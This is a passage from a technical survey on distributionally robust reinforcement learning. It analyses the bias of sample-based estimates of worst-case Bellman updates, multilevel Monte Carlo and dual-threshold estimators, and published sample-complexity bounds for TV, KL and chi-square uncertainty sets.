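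Now let P̂ be the observed frequencies from any number of independent next states. P̂ is random, but its average is P₀. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Writing W with the centre of the set as a subscript,

E[ W_P̂(V) ] ≥ W_P₀(V)

The plug-in estimate is therefore too high on average, or exactly right. With costs instead of rewards, the worst case is a maximum and the estimate is too low, so in both settings the bias makes the worst case look better than it is.

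More samples can reduce the bias and never increase it, so the bias is largest with a single sample. The frequencies from n samples are the average of the n sets of frequencies obtained by leaving out one sample at a time. Because the estimate is convex in the frequencies, its expected value with n samples is no higher than with n − 1.

The same bias appears in the dual formulas. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025) uses a Sinkhorn ball, a smoothed version of a Wasserstein ball. Its algorithm puts one observed next state into the dual formula and then maximises over λ. For any λ fixed in advance, the one-sample expression is correct on average. But the algorithm chooses λ separately for each sample, whereas the exact formula requires one λ for all possible next states. Lu, Sester and Zhang show that choosing λ after seeing the sample makes the expected target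 at least as high as the exact one, and they describe the difference as an upward bias.

The argument so far concerns a single update with V held fixed. A value computed from an entire estimated model can be biased even in the standard problem. For example, with 100 observed steps in the up state, 1/(1 − 0.9p̂) averages about 5.37 instead of 5.26 because the formula is convex in p̂. TD learning avoids this bias by making many small updates, each correct on average for the current V. In the robust problem, each update is wrong on average, so making the updates smaller or more numerous does not remove the bias.

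### Noise in the value estimate works in the opposite direction

W(V) also depends on V, which the learner can only estimate. For a fixed set, W(V) is a minimum of functions that are linear in V, so it is concave in V. If the estimate of V has zero-mean noise that is independent of the next-state samples, then by Jensen's inequality the estimate of W(V) is too low on average.

In the delivery example from the previous section, the adversary sets the probability of a machine between 0.4 and 0.6, the alternative is a refund of 4.5, and the correct worst-case value is about 3.94. Suppose the learner's estimate of the machine's value is too high by 1.5 half the time and too low by 1.5 the other half. When it is too high, the machine seems better than the refund, so the adversary makes machines rarer and the result is 4.73. When it is too low, the adversary makes machines more common and the result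 is 3.04. The average is 3.89, slightly below the correct value. This bias arises only because the errors change which outcome looks worse. They would cancel if the machine's estimated value always stayed below 4.5.

Q-learning can have a similar bias in the opposite direction. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) explains that the maximum over noisy action values is too high on average, even when each value is correct on average. In the paper's simulation, adding zero-mean noise to the action values inflated targets that used the maximum but had little effect on targets that averaged over the policy's actions. This bias comes from errors in the values being maximized, so it is consistent with the earlier claim that the maximum in Q-learning does no harm, which concerned the randomness of the next state.

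The two robust biases won't necessarily cancel, because the upward one depends on the number of next states in each update and the downward one depends on the noise in V. When V comes from the same transitions as P̂, that noise isn't independent of P̂, and the simple argument that it biases the update downward no longer applies.

### What one sample gives for each set

With a contamination set, the one-sample method gives the unbiased update described earlier, and the machine's value converges to the correct 3.69. Wang and Zou derive the update this way.

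A TV ball around a single observed outcome lets the adversary move δ of probability from that outcome to the worst state. The one-sample estimate is then

(1 − δ)V(s′) + δ min V

which is the same as the contamination estimate. A learner who intends to use a TV ball therefore ends up evaluating the contamination set, and values the machine at 3.69 instead of 3.57. With the Wasserstein ball, the machine again comes out at 3.69, because its two states are at distance 1.

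The error of 0.12 is small only because the machine's good outcome is common. On average, the one-sample estimate takes δ of probability from all outcomes in proportion to their likelihood, while the true adversary takes it from the best ones. The bias is therefore δ times the difference between the average value of the best δ share of outcomes and the average value of all outcomes. For example, a state-action pair that leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.1 and to a state worth 0 otherwise has a nominal expectation of 1. A TV adversary with δ = 0.1 can remove the good outcome, so the worst-case expectation is 0. The one-sample estimate averages 0.9, which lowers the nominal expectation by only 0.1 instead of the intended 1.

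For KL and chi-square, the protection always disappears completely. These balls exclude any outcome with zero probability at the centre, so a ball around one observation contains only the observed outcome. The estimate of W(V) is then V(s′), which gives the standard TD target. The machine's value converges to 5.26 for any radius, even though raising δ from 0.1 to 10 lowers the robust value from 3.02 to 1, the value of a machine that always fails after one step.

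Liang and colleagues show the same thing with the dual formula for the Cressie-Read family of divergences, which includes chi-square and KL. With one observed value x, their objective is η when η is at most x, and η − c(η − x) when η is larger, where c is a constant above 1 that depends on the radius. The objective rises until η = x and then falls, so its maximum is x. They conclude that the robust operator reduces to the ordinary operator when it is applied to a single sample.

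The one-sample method always gives a value between the robust and standard values. The result can't be below the robust value because the method's expected updates are never too low. It also can't exceed the standard value, because the ball around the observed outcome includes that outcome, so the estimate of W(V) is never higher than V(s′).

Larger batches reduce the bias much faster for some sets than for others. The following table gives the value that the machine's estimate converges to when each update uses a fresh batch of next states, with δ = 0.1.

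| Next states per update | Total variation | Chi-square | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.69 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.93 | 3.42 |
| 100 | 3.57 | 3.65 | 3.04 |
| Exact robust value | 3.57 | 3.63 | 3.02 |

Under TV, the worst-case expectation is linear in the survival probability except for a bend at 0.1. The bias comes only from batches with a survival frequency below 0.1, which with ten samples means batches where all ten are failures. Under chi-square and KL, the function is curved everywhere. A batch of ten also has a 35% chance of containing no failures, in which case a KL or chi-square ball of any radius excludes failure and the estimate assumes the machine never fails.

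*Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) proves that for KL sets with a small enough radius, the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of samples per update. Random error shrinks only as 1/√n, so it eventually exceeds the bias. The bound has a constant of 4,480 and grows with the inverse cube of the smallest positive probability, so it is far too loose to predict the bias in practice. The dependence on rare outcomes is still plausible, because an estimate ignores a rare bad outcome if the batch doesn't include it.

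Batches also require repeated samples from the same state and action. A simulator can supply them, but a learner following a single trajectory observes only one next state per visit and may not return to the same state for a long time.

### How a bias per update becomes an error in the value

Suppose that the average estimate of W(V) is off by at most b at every state-action pair. The average update then differs from the correct robust update by at most γb. Let Ṽ be the value function that the biased updates converge to, and let D be its largest distance from the robust value function. The distance D has two sources. The bias contributes at most γb. The rest comes from applying the correct update to Ṽ instead of to the robust value function, which contributes at most γD, because W(V) changes by no more than the largest change in V. (This is the same fact that made the robust operator a contraction,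 and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) lists it among its technical tools.) So D ≤ γb + γD, and

D ≤ γb / (1 − γ)

Lu and colleagues use a similar bound for neural networks. If applying the robust update changes a network's output by less than some tolerance everywhere, the output differs from the exact robust values by at most that tolerance divided by 1 − γ.

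At γ = 0.9 the multiplier γ/(1 − γ) is 9, and at γ = 0.99 it is 99. The error reaches the bound when the bias is the same at every state, because every future step then adds the same bias, discounted. For the machine, the error is smaller because the down state has no bias and the machine eventually ends up there. With the one-sample TV update, the bias at the value it converges to is 0.01 × 3.69, or about 0.037. The bound is 0.33 and the actual error is 0.12. With the one-sample KL update, the bias is about 0.83, the bound is 7.4 and the actual error is 2.24.

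Running the algorithm for longer does not remove this error. With step sizes that shrink over time, TD learning averages out the random part of its targets, but an average of biased targets is still biased. For long-run average reward, Xu and colleagues bound the expected squared error after T updates. In their bound, the effect of the starting guess falls as 1/T² and the effect of random noise as 1/T, but the bias term grows with the logarithm of T. To reach a given accuracy, the learner therefore has to make the bias of each update small enough, however many updates it performs.

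## How can the robust update be estimated from samples?

To learn accurate robust values, a learner has to keep the bias in each estimate of W(V) small without drawing too many samples at every update. With a contamination set, a single sample gives an unbiased estimate. With the other sets, the learner can pool all the data into one estimate of the kernel, draw a fresh batch at every update, combine batches of random size so that their biases cancel, or learn the adversary's response along with the value function.

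### One sample for contamination sets

Wang and Zou build a complete Q-learning algorithm on the contamination target described earlier. The algorithm uses costs instead of rewards, so it takes the highest entry of the value function rather than the lowest. It stores only one number per state-action pair and converges for every discount factor below 1, whereas the method of Roy and colleagues requires γ(1 + β) < 1.

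The target equals an ordinary TD target with discount γ(1 − δ) and an extra reward of γδ min V. For the machine, min V is 0, so its robust value is its standard value at a discount factor of 0.81, or 1/(1 − 0.81 × 0.9) ≈ 3.69. The target is also slightly less noisy than in ordinary TD because the sampled next state has less weight.

For robust Q-learning from a single trajectory, Wang and Zou prove that the number of samples needed for an error of order ε is, up to logarithmic factors,

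1/(μ_min (1 − γ)⁵ ε²) + t_mix/(μ_min (1 − γ))

Here μ_min is the long-run share of steps the trajectory spends at its least visited state-action pair, and t_mix is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting point has little effect on the current state. This bound matched the one cited for ordinary Q-learning in 2021, up to a constant. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* cites a later analysis of ordinary Q-learning that has (1 − γ)⁴ in place of (1 − γ)⁵. The contamination rule is so close to the ordinary one that a similar improvement seems likely for it too.

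### Estimating the kernel once

The plug-in method works for any of the five sets. The learner estimates the kernel from n next states per state-action pair and then runs the robust iteration around the estimate P̂. With S states and A actions, this takes nSA samples, and the iterations need no new ones.

Every iteration reuses the same data, so one might worry that errors build up in some complicated way. For a fixed policy they do not. Let V be the true robust value function, D the largest error in the plug-in values, and e the largest error in the worst-case expectation of V when P̂ replaces P₀. The contraction argument used earlier for biased updates then gives

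D ≤ γe / (1 − γ)

The error e involves only the true value function, which does not depend on the data, so P̂ only needs to give a good estimate of the worst-case expectation of that one function.

For the machine with 88 survivals in 100 steps and a TV ball of radius 0.1, e is 0.02 × 3.57, or about 0.071. The actual error is 0.22, within the bound of 0.64. In general, by the dual formula for TV, e is at most the largest sampling error in the mean of min(V, α) over all α. That error is of order span/√n, so n of order span²/(ε²(1 − γ)²) is enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Sharper bounds exist, and the next section compares them with those for the standard problem.

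Pooling the data also makes the bias as small as possible, because the bias of a plug-in estimate never increases with the number of samples. Suppose we have 1,000 steps from the up state and a KL ball of radius 0.1. If we split the steps into batches of ten and use one batch per update, the estimate moves towards 3.42. If we use all 1,000 steps to estimate the kernel once, the average estimate is within about 0.01 of the correct value, 3.02, although a single estimate typically has a random error of about 0.12.

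The drawback is that a full table of transition probabilities takes more memory. It has S²A entries, compared with SA for a table of action values. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 million entries instead of 10,000. The gap is smaller if the learner stores only the transitions it has observed, since each state-action pair then has at most n nonzero frequencies.

### A fresh batch for every update

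A learner can avoid storing a kernel by drawing n next states for one state-action pair, computing the worst-case expectation from their frequencies, updating the value and discarding the batch. *Provably Efficient Q-learning* describes earlier KL methods this way and notes that they need only SA memory but must be able to query any state-action pair on demand, which a single trajectory does not allow.

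The number of samples this takes depends on the step size. If each update replaces the old value entirely, the errors combine much as in the plug-in method, and the starting error is multiplied by γ at each update. For γ = 0.9, reducing a starting error of 3.57 to 0.01 takes 56 updates. Each update needs a new batch, so the learner uses 56 times as many samples as a plug-in estimate with the same n.

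TD learning uses small steps, so it can tolerate very noisy targets but not biased ones. The learner has to draw batches large enough to make the bias small, even though much smaller batches would be enough to handle the noise. An estimator with the low bias of a large batch that needed only as many samples on average as a small one would suit TD better, even if it were noisier.

### Multilevel Monte Carlo

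Multilevel Monte Carlo is such an estimator. Let w(m) be the expected plug-in estimate of W(V) from m samples. For the machine with a KL ball of radius 0.1, and as a multiple of the value v of being up, it is:

| Samples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected estimate | 0.900 | 0.860 | 0.828 | 0.796 | 0.768 | 0.743 |

The exact value equals the one-sample figure plus all the later changes:

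W(V) = w(1) + [w(2) − w(1)] + [w(4) − w(2)] + [w(8) − w(4)] + …

The intermediate terms in this telescoping sum cancel, so a learner who can estimate every change without bias can also estimate W(V) without bias.

To estimate the change at level n, draw 2ⁿ⁺¹ samples and split them into two halves of 2ⁿ. Compute the plug-in estimate from all the samples and from each half, and take

Δₙ = (estimate from all) − ½ (estimate from one half + estimate from the other)

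The expected value of Δₙ is w(2ⁿ⁺¹) − w(2ⁿ), as required. The frequencies in the whole batch are the average of the frequencies in its halves, and the worst-case expectation is convex in those frequencies, so Δₙ is never positive and a correction never raises the estimate.

There are infinitely many levels, so the learner picks one at random. If it picks level n with probability pₙ, the estimate is

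(estimate from one sample) + Δₙ / pₙ

Dividing by pₙ compensates for how rarely the learner picks that level. On average, the second term equals the sum of all the expected changes, so the whole estimate is unbiased.

### Which levels can a learner afford?

The probabilities have to fall fast enough to keep large batches rare but not so fast that the division by pₙ produces enormous corrections. Let pₙ = (1 − r)rⁿ, with r between 0 and 1. The expected number of samples is

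Σ pₙ 2ⁿ⁺¹ = 2(1 − r) Σ (2r)ⁿ

which is finite only if r < 1/2. The variance of the estimate is finite only if Σ E[Δₙ²]/pₙ is finite, so it depends on how quickly the corrections shrink.

Suppose first that the worst-case expectation is a smooth function of the nominal probabilities near P₀. The frequencies in a half-batch differ from P₀ by an amount of order 2⁻ⁿᐟ². The terms that are linear in these differences cancel in Δₙ, because the frequencies in the whole batch are the average of those in its halves. The remaining terms are quadratic, so Δₙ is of order 2⁻ⁿ and its square is of order 4⁻ⁿ. The variance sum then behaves like Σ (1/(4r))ⁿ, which is finite if r > 1/4. Any r between 1/4 and 1/2 therefore gives an unbiased estimate with finite variance and a finite expected number of samples. At r = 0.35, for example, the estimate uses 4.3 samples on average.

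The cancellation fails at a kink, such as the bend at a survival probability of 0.1 in the machine's worst-case expectation under TV. If the true survival probability is exactly 0.1, the estimates from the two halves of a batch often fall on opposite sides of the kink. The correction is then of order 2⁻ⁿᐟ², and its square is of order 2⁻ⁿ. The variance sum behaves like Σ (1/(2r))ⁿ, which is finite only if r > 1/2. No r satisfies this and also keeps the expected number of samples finite.

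More generally, TV has a kink wherever the best few outcomes have a total probability of exactly δ. The original machine, with p = 0.9, is far from any kink. Its correction at level 3 is nonzero only if all eight samples in one of the halves are failures, which almost never happens. But the learner does not know P₀, so it cannot rule out a kink. If the nominal kernel is close to a kink, the variance is finite but can be very large, because small and medium batches look much like those from a kernel at the kink.

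### Truncating the levels

Xu and colleagues avoid the conflict by limiting the level to at most N. They take r = 1/2, so each level adds the same amount to the expected number of samples and, at a kink, about the same amount to the variance. Both totals grow only linearly in N, but would be infinite without the limit.

Levels 0 to N − 1 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and level N gets the remaining 2⁻ᴺ. Each level n below N contributes 2ⁿ⁺¹ × 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = 1 to the expected number of samples. Level N contributes 2ᴺ⁺¹ × 2⁻ᴺ = 2, so the total is N + 2.

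The telescoping sum now stops at level N, so the expected estimate is w(2ᴺ⁺¹), which means the truncated estimator has exactly the same bias as a plug-in estimate from 2ᴺ⁺¹ samples. With N = 10, it uses 12 samples on average but has the same bias as a plug-in estimate from 2,048. It draws a batch of that size only about once in every thousand updates.

For TV and Wasserstein sets, Xu and colleagues bound the bias by a constant times 2⁻ᴺᐟ² times the span of V, and the variance by a constant times N times the squared span. In the smooth case the bias falls faster, like 2⁻ᴺ. Their TV bounds also contain a factor of 1 + 1/δ, which is large for small radii but seems to come from the way they write the dual problem. In the TV formula given earlier, α stays between the smallest and largest values of V, so moving the centre of the ball changes W(V) by at most the span times the TV distance moved,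 whatever the radius.

A single estimate can be noisy. In the machine example with the KL ball, suppose the learner picks level 0, which has probability 1/2, and draws one survival and one failure. The plug-in estimate from both samples is 0.28v, the average of the estimates from the two halves is 0.5v, and the correction after division by 1/2 is −0.44v. The final estimate is 0.56v if the survival came first and −0.44v if the failure did. The second figure is impossible as an expected value, but the noise averages out over many updates.

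The telescoping argument requires the first term to come from a single sample. An early version of the algorithm by Xu and colleagues listed the whole-batch estimate as the first term, although the proofs in both that version and the later one use the one-sample estimate. For the machine with a TV ball, the whole-batch version averages about 0.79v instead of 0.8v with many levels, and the machine's value converges to 3.47 instead of 3.57. Implementations should therefore use the one-sample estimate, as the proofs do.

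In discounted evaluation, an average bias of b in W(V) can cause an error of γb/(1 − γ) in the value. To keep this error to at most 0.01 at γ = 0.9, b can be at most about 0.0011. With a span of 3.57 and ignoring constants, the pessimistic rate 2⁻ᴺᐟ² gives N = 24, or 26 samples per update on average. A fixed batch with the same guarantee would need about 10 million. The extra variance increases the number of updates by a factor of up to order N, which is small compared with the reduction in samples per update. Xu and colleagues use the estimator for long-run average reward, where they need on the order of 1/ε² samples in total, up to logarithmic factors.

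### Did earlier multilevel estimators need infinitely many samples?

Xu and colleagues motivate truncation by saying that earlier multilevel estimators need an infinite expected number of samples because the number of levels is unbounded. They cite two papers by Blanchet and coauthors on the general method and the average-reward paper by Wang and colleagues. Their calculation draws the level from a geometric distribution with parameter below 1/2, which means r > 1/2 in the notation above. For such r, the expected number of samples is indeed infinite.

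However, an unbounded number of levels is not enough to cause this. With r = 0.35 the number of levels is also unbounded, yet the estimator uses 4.3 samples on average. In the smooth case r does not need to exceed 1/2, so the statement is too broad for multilevel estimators in general. It fairly describes what happens when the estimator is required to have finite variance at a kink, and the TV and Wasserstein sets that Xu and colleagues study both have kinks.

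KL sets are smooth as long as the adversary cannot make the worst outcome certain. For these sets, *Provably Efficient Q-learning* lists a finite sample complexity for a model-free method that Wang, Si, Blanchet and Zhou published in 2023. The bound requires δ to be small compared with the smallest nominal transition probability, which keeps the problem in the smooth region.

### Learning the adversary's threshold

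The dual formulas suggest another approach. If the learner knew the best α in the TV formula, then

r + γ [ min(V(s′), α) − δ(α − min V) ]

would be an unbiased one-sample target. With the wrong α, the expected target is too low, because W(V) is the maximum over α. So a learner with a poorly chosen but fixed α is too pessimistic, while one who chooses α separately for each sample is too optimistic.

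The learner can improve α from the same transitions. The slope of the dual expression in α is the probability that the next state's value exceeds α, minus δ. After each transition, the learner can raise α by a small step times 1 − δ if V(s′) is above α, and lower it by the same step times δ otherwise. This is a standard way to estimate a quantile, and α settles where the next state's value exceeds it with probability of about δ. The learner needs only one extra number for each state-action pair.

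For chi-square and KL sets, the dual expressions are nonlinear in P₀ even at the correct dual variable. In addition to estimating that variable, the learner therefore has to keep running averages of the quantities inside the standard deviation or the logarithm, respectively.

The best dual variable also changes whenever V does. *Provably Efficient Q-learning* discusses a 2023 method by Yang and others that updates the dual variable by stochastic gradient ascent alongside the action values. This method penalises the adversary for moving away from P₀ instead of confining it to a ball. The dual variable has to converge faster than the values, which slows down the whole algorithm. The method's reported error for chi-square sets falls as t⁻¹ᐟ³ after t steps, compared with t⁻¹ᐟ² for ordinary Q-learning. Reducing the error by a factor of ten therefore takes 1,000 times as many steps, compared with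 100 times for ordinary Q-learning.

For TV sets, *Provably Efficient Q-learning*, last revised in October 2026, instead turns each observed next state into a sample from the worst-case kernel. If the observed state's value is above a threshold, the learner replaces that state with the worst state. If the value is below the threshold, the learner keeps the observed state. If the value equals the threshold, the learner picks one of the two at random, with the odds set so that the total probability moved is δ. In the machine example, the learner treats one survival in nine as a failure, so the machine appears to survive with probability 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, the worst case.

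This works only if the learner accounts for error in its estimate of the threshold. If the estimate were just below v, the learner would turn every survival into a failure, and the worst-case expectation would be 0 instead of 0.8v. The algorithm therefore estimates a narrow interval around the threshold and the probability of redirecting a state whose value falls inside it. It finds the interval by bisection. At each step, it counts how often the next state's value exceeds the midpoint, compares that frequency with δ, and keeps the half that should contain the threshold.

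The learner must also hold V fixed while it estimates the threshold, so the algorithm works in stages. In each stage, it updates the action values using an older value function, for which it already has thresholds. It uses the same transitions to estimate thresholds for a newer value function, ready for the next stage. The learner therefore estimates each threshold from one stage's data and applies it to the next stage's data, while memory stays proportional to SA. The resampling trick depends on the form of the TV worst case, so it does not carry over directly to KL or chi-square sets.

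### What the rates show

The table gives the main published bounds, omitting constants and logarithms, for discounted problems with a separate value for each state-action pair. p_min is the smallest nominal transition probability. The contamination bound comes from Wang and Zou, and *Provably Efficient Q-learning* reports the others.

| Method | Set | Data | Memory | Samples for error ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
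| Plug-in (Shi and colleagues) | TV | Generative model | S²A | SA / (ε² (1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, δ}) |
| Resampling (*Provably Efficient Q-learning*) | TV | Generative model | SA | SA / (ε² (1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, δ}) |
| Resampling (*Provably Efficient Q-learning*) | TV | One trajectory | SA | 1 / (μ_min ε² (1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, δ}) + t_mix / (μ_min (1 − γ)) |
| One-sample rule (Wang and Zou) | Contamination | One trajectory | SA | 1 / (μ_min ε² (1 − γ)⁵) + t_mix / (μ_min (1 − γ)) |
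| Wang, Si, Blanchet and Zhou (2023) | KL | Generative model | SA | SA / (ε² (1 − γ)⁵ δ⁴ p_min⁶) |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | KL | Generative model | SA | SA / (ε² (1 − γ)⁴ p_min³) |
| Learned dual variable (Yang and others, 2023) | Chi-square | One trajectory | SA | (1/(1 − γ)⁶ + t_mix³) / (μ_min⁹ ε³ (1 − γ)⁹) |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because they have the same set and the same kind of data. Avoiding a stored kernel multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. *Provably Efficient Q-learning* states that ordinary Q-learning has the same disadvantage and cannot avoid it, and conjectures that robust Q-learning cannot avoid it either.

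Comparisons between different uncertainty sets are less informative, because the target values differ and the bounds depend on different quantities. Some of the bounds are clearly loose. The 2023 KL bound goes to infinity as δ goes to 0, even though the robust problem then becomes the standard one, and the later variance-reduced bound doesn't depend on δ. If p_min is 0.1, replacing p_min⁶ with p_min³ alone improves the bound by a factor of 1,000. For the chi-square method, 100 equally visited state-action pairs would make the factor 1/μ_min⁹ equal to 10¹⁸. A bound this large still establishes that the method converges at a known rate in ε, but it is no guide to how much data to collect.

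All of these bounds are for control, which means finding the best policy or its action values, but they also apply to evaluating a deterministic policy. If we keep only the policy's action in each state, no other policy is possible, so a control algorithm returns its robust value, with A = 1 in the bound. For a randomised policy, the algorithm has to average over the policy's actions instead of taking the maximum. Wang and Zou say that their design and analysis extend readily to TD learning.

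Lower bounds for Q-learning do not carry over to policy evaluation in the same way. A proof that Q-learning needs an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) in samples when it must choose among actions does not show that TD learning needs that factor to evaluate a fixed policy. The conjecture about robust Q-learning therefore leaves open whether evaluation without a stored kernel has the same sample complexity.

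Li and colleagues use robust TD within a control algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. If the step sizes for the policy updates increase over time, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples in total, up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy within ε of optimal. With constant step sizes, their bound is of order 1/ε³.

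## Does robust evaluation need more samples than standard evaluation?

Whether robust evaluation needs more samples depends on the uncertainty set. If we compare the hardest problem of each kind, the robust problem with a TV set never needs more samples than the standard problem and often needs fewer, while with a chi-square or KL set it can need far more. Most of the sharp bounds behind this comparison are for finding a near-optimal policy, and they do not automatically hold for evaluating a fixed one.

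### Bounds for evaluation and bounds for policy learning

For standard evaluation there is a direct result. Pananjady and Wainwright (2019), in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, give the learner n independent next states from each of S states, drawn under the policy, and measure the largest error at any state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the plug-in estimate needs a total of about

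S / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

samples, where "about" ignores constants and logarithms, here and below. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can guarantee more on the hardest problems. Statisticians call this a minimax rate. The lower bound uses copies of a two-state chain much like the machine, in which the first state repeats with some probability and the second is permanent.

Because most problems are easier than the hardest one, Pananjady and Wainwright also bound the error for each individual problem. This bound adds up the standard deviation of the next state's value over all discounted future visits. In a three-state example with γ = 0.99, it is 10 times smaller than the worst-case bound, which reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 100.

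For robust evaluation, Yang and colleagues show that the plug-in value of a fixed policy is approximately normal in large samples, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. As in standard evaluation, one part of the variance is the sampling noise in a single Bellman update and the other carries that noise through later steps, but here those steps follow the worst-case kernel. The result covers TV, chi-square and KL sets, assuming that no two states have the same value. It gives a confidence interval for one problem, but not a sample size that is enough for all problems.

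The previous section applied control bounds to evaluation by leaving only one action in each state. This works for bounds on the error of the estimated values, but not for policy-learning bounds, which limit how far the robust value of the learned policy falls below the best achievable. With one action per state there is only one possible policy, so that shortfall is always zero, however inaccurate the value estimates are.

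In their proof, Shi and colleagues split the shortfall into two main evaluation errors, one for the optimal policy and one for the learned policy. The optimal policy doesn't depend on the data, so the part of the proof that covers it should also work for any other fixed policy, with S in place of SA. Yang and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most twice the largest evaluation error over all policies, so evaluating every policy accurately is enough to learn a good one.

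Lower bounds for policy learning do not apply to policy evaluation, for the same reason that lower bounds for Q-learning do not. The hard cases for evaluation will therefore be the machine and a variant of it.

### The published rates

The table gives the rates for finding a policy within ε of the best, using a generative model. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the number of samples per state-action pair is the value in the last column divided by ε².

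| Problem | Total samples | Per pair, × 1/ε² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) | 1,000,000 |
| TV | SA / ((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, δ} ε²) | 100,000 |
| Chi-square, upper bound | SA (1 + δ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) | 110 million |
| Chi-square, lower bound | SA δ / (min{1, (1 − γ)⁴ (1 + δ)⁴} ε²) | 6.8 million |

The robust rows come from Shi and colleagues, whose TV upper bound has a matching lower bound. When δ is below 1 − γ, the TV rate equals the standard one. Above that, it is smaller by a factor of δ/(1 − γ), or 10 in the example. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* reports the same rate for sets defined by Lp distances. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives minimax rates for TV sets when reward is averaged instead of discounted.

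For chi-square sets, the lower bound in the table applies when δ is at least (1 − γ)/4. For smaller δ, the lower bound equals the standard rate. The bound in the table rises with δ until δ is about 1, then falls below the standard rate, and exceeds it again only when δ passes 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million at γ = 0.99. The bound therefore left open whether some chi-square sets might be easier than the standard problem.

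Later work has narrowed the gap. The KL paper lists an upper bound for chi-square sets of

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) × (1 + max{δ, √δ}/(1 − γ))

and a lower bound with δ in place of the maximum. It credits both to Shi and colleagues, although the April 2024 revision of their paper has the weaker bounds in the table. In the example, the sharper bounds are about 33 million and 11 million, so a chi-square set needs between 11 and 33 times as many samples as the standard problem. According to Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the two bounds match when δ is at most about (1 − γ)² and again when it is at least about 1. In the second range the rate is SAδ/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which is 100 times the standard rate at δ = 1 and γ = 0.99. They conclude that chi-square sets never need fewer samples than the standard problem.

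KL bounds also depend on p_min, the smallest positive transition probability under the nominal kernel. For δ up to 1, the upper bound in the KL paper is the standard rate multiplied by

min{ exp(2δ/p_min), 1 + 2√δ/p_min, 2/p_min } + √δ/(1 − γ)

and for δ between 1 − γ and log(1/p_min) the lower bound is the standard rate multiplied by

max{ 1, δ exp(δ)/(1 − γ), δ²(1 − γ)/p_min }

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, these give the following numbers of samples per state-action pair, again to be divided by ε².

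| p_min | Lower bound | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 11 million | 39 million |
| 0.001 | 11 million | 670 million |
| 0.000001 | 100 million | 630 billion |

The best earlier upper bound that the paper lists, SA/(p_min(1 − γ)⁴ε²), would give a billion in the first row. The new bound also falls to the standard rate when δ is below both (1 − γ)² and p_min. This is expected, because a KL ball of radius zero contains only the nominal kernel. For rare transitions, the upper and lower bounds are still far apart. At γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.0001 and a radius just under 0.01, the bounds in the paper's tables differ by a factor of about 1,000, although its introduction gives the largest gap for those values as about 100.

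Learning becomes easy again for very large KL radii. Once δ reaches log(1/p_min), the adversary can make the worst possible next state certain at every state-action pair. The learner then only needs to find out which next states are possible, which takes about SA/p_min samples regardless of the desired accuracy. For the machine with a failure probability of 0.1, the threshold is 2.3. At that radius, the worst machine always fails after one step and is worth 1. A learner who knows this needs to see only one failure, and 44 observed steps include at least one with 99% probability.

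### How the bounds lost a factor of S

The first polynomial bounds for these problems grew with S² instead of S. For TV sets, Yang and colleagues proved a bound of S²A/(δ²(1 − γ)⁴ε²), and Shi and colleagues list a 2022 bound by Panaganti and Kalathil of S²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). With 1,000 states, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and ε = 1, these come to 10¹³ and 10¹¹ samples per state-action pair, compared with 10⁵ for Shi and colleagues' own bound. The 2022 bounds were still an advance over some earlier KL bounds, which contained a factor of exp(1/(1 − γ)), or about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. Yang and colleagues wrote that such results had given the misleading impression that robust problems are exponentially hard.

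The extra factor of S came from the method of proof. Ordinary bounds on sampling error assume a value function chosen in advance, so they don't apply to the learned values, which depend on the same samples as the estimated kernel. Yang and colleagues instead required the estimated update to be accurate for every possible value function at once. They covered the space of value functions with a fine grid, whose size grows exponentially with S. The bound depends on the logarithm of that size, which adds a factor of S to the samples needed per pair.

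Shi and colleagues use a leave-one-out argument instead. To study the sampling error at one state, they compare the learned values with those from a similar problem built without that state's samples. The values from the similar problem are independent of those samples and close to the learned values, so ordinary bounds apply after a small correction. Pananjady and Wainwright use the same idea for standard evaluation.

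For a fixed policy, we can avoid the extra factor without this argument because, as the previous section showed, the estimated kernel only has to be accurate for the true robust value function, which doesn't depend on the data. Leave-one-out arguments can still help to get the best dependence on γ.

The 1/δ² factor in Yang and colleagues' bound also came from the proof, which has to cover a range of dual variables that grows without limit as δ goes to zero.

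### Why a TV set limits the span

Robust evaluation under TV needs fewer samples because the span of the robust value function is limited. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span of a standard value function can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), for example when one state gives a reward of 1 forever and another gives 0 forever. A TV adversary prevents such large differences because, at every step and from any state, it can move a share δ of the probability to the worst state.

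Let M and m be the largest and smallest robust values. One choice open to the adversary is to follow the nominal kernel with probability 1 − δ and jump to the worst state otherwise. The expected next-state value is then at most (1 − δ)M + δm, and the true worst case can't be higher. Applying this at the best state gives

M ≤ 1 + γ[(1 − δ)M + δm]

At the worst state, the reward is at least 0 and the next state is worth at least m, so m ≥ γm. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives M − m ≤ 1 + γ(1 − δ)(M − m), and therefore

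M − m ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

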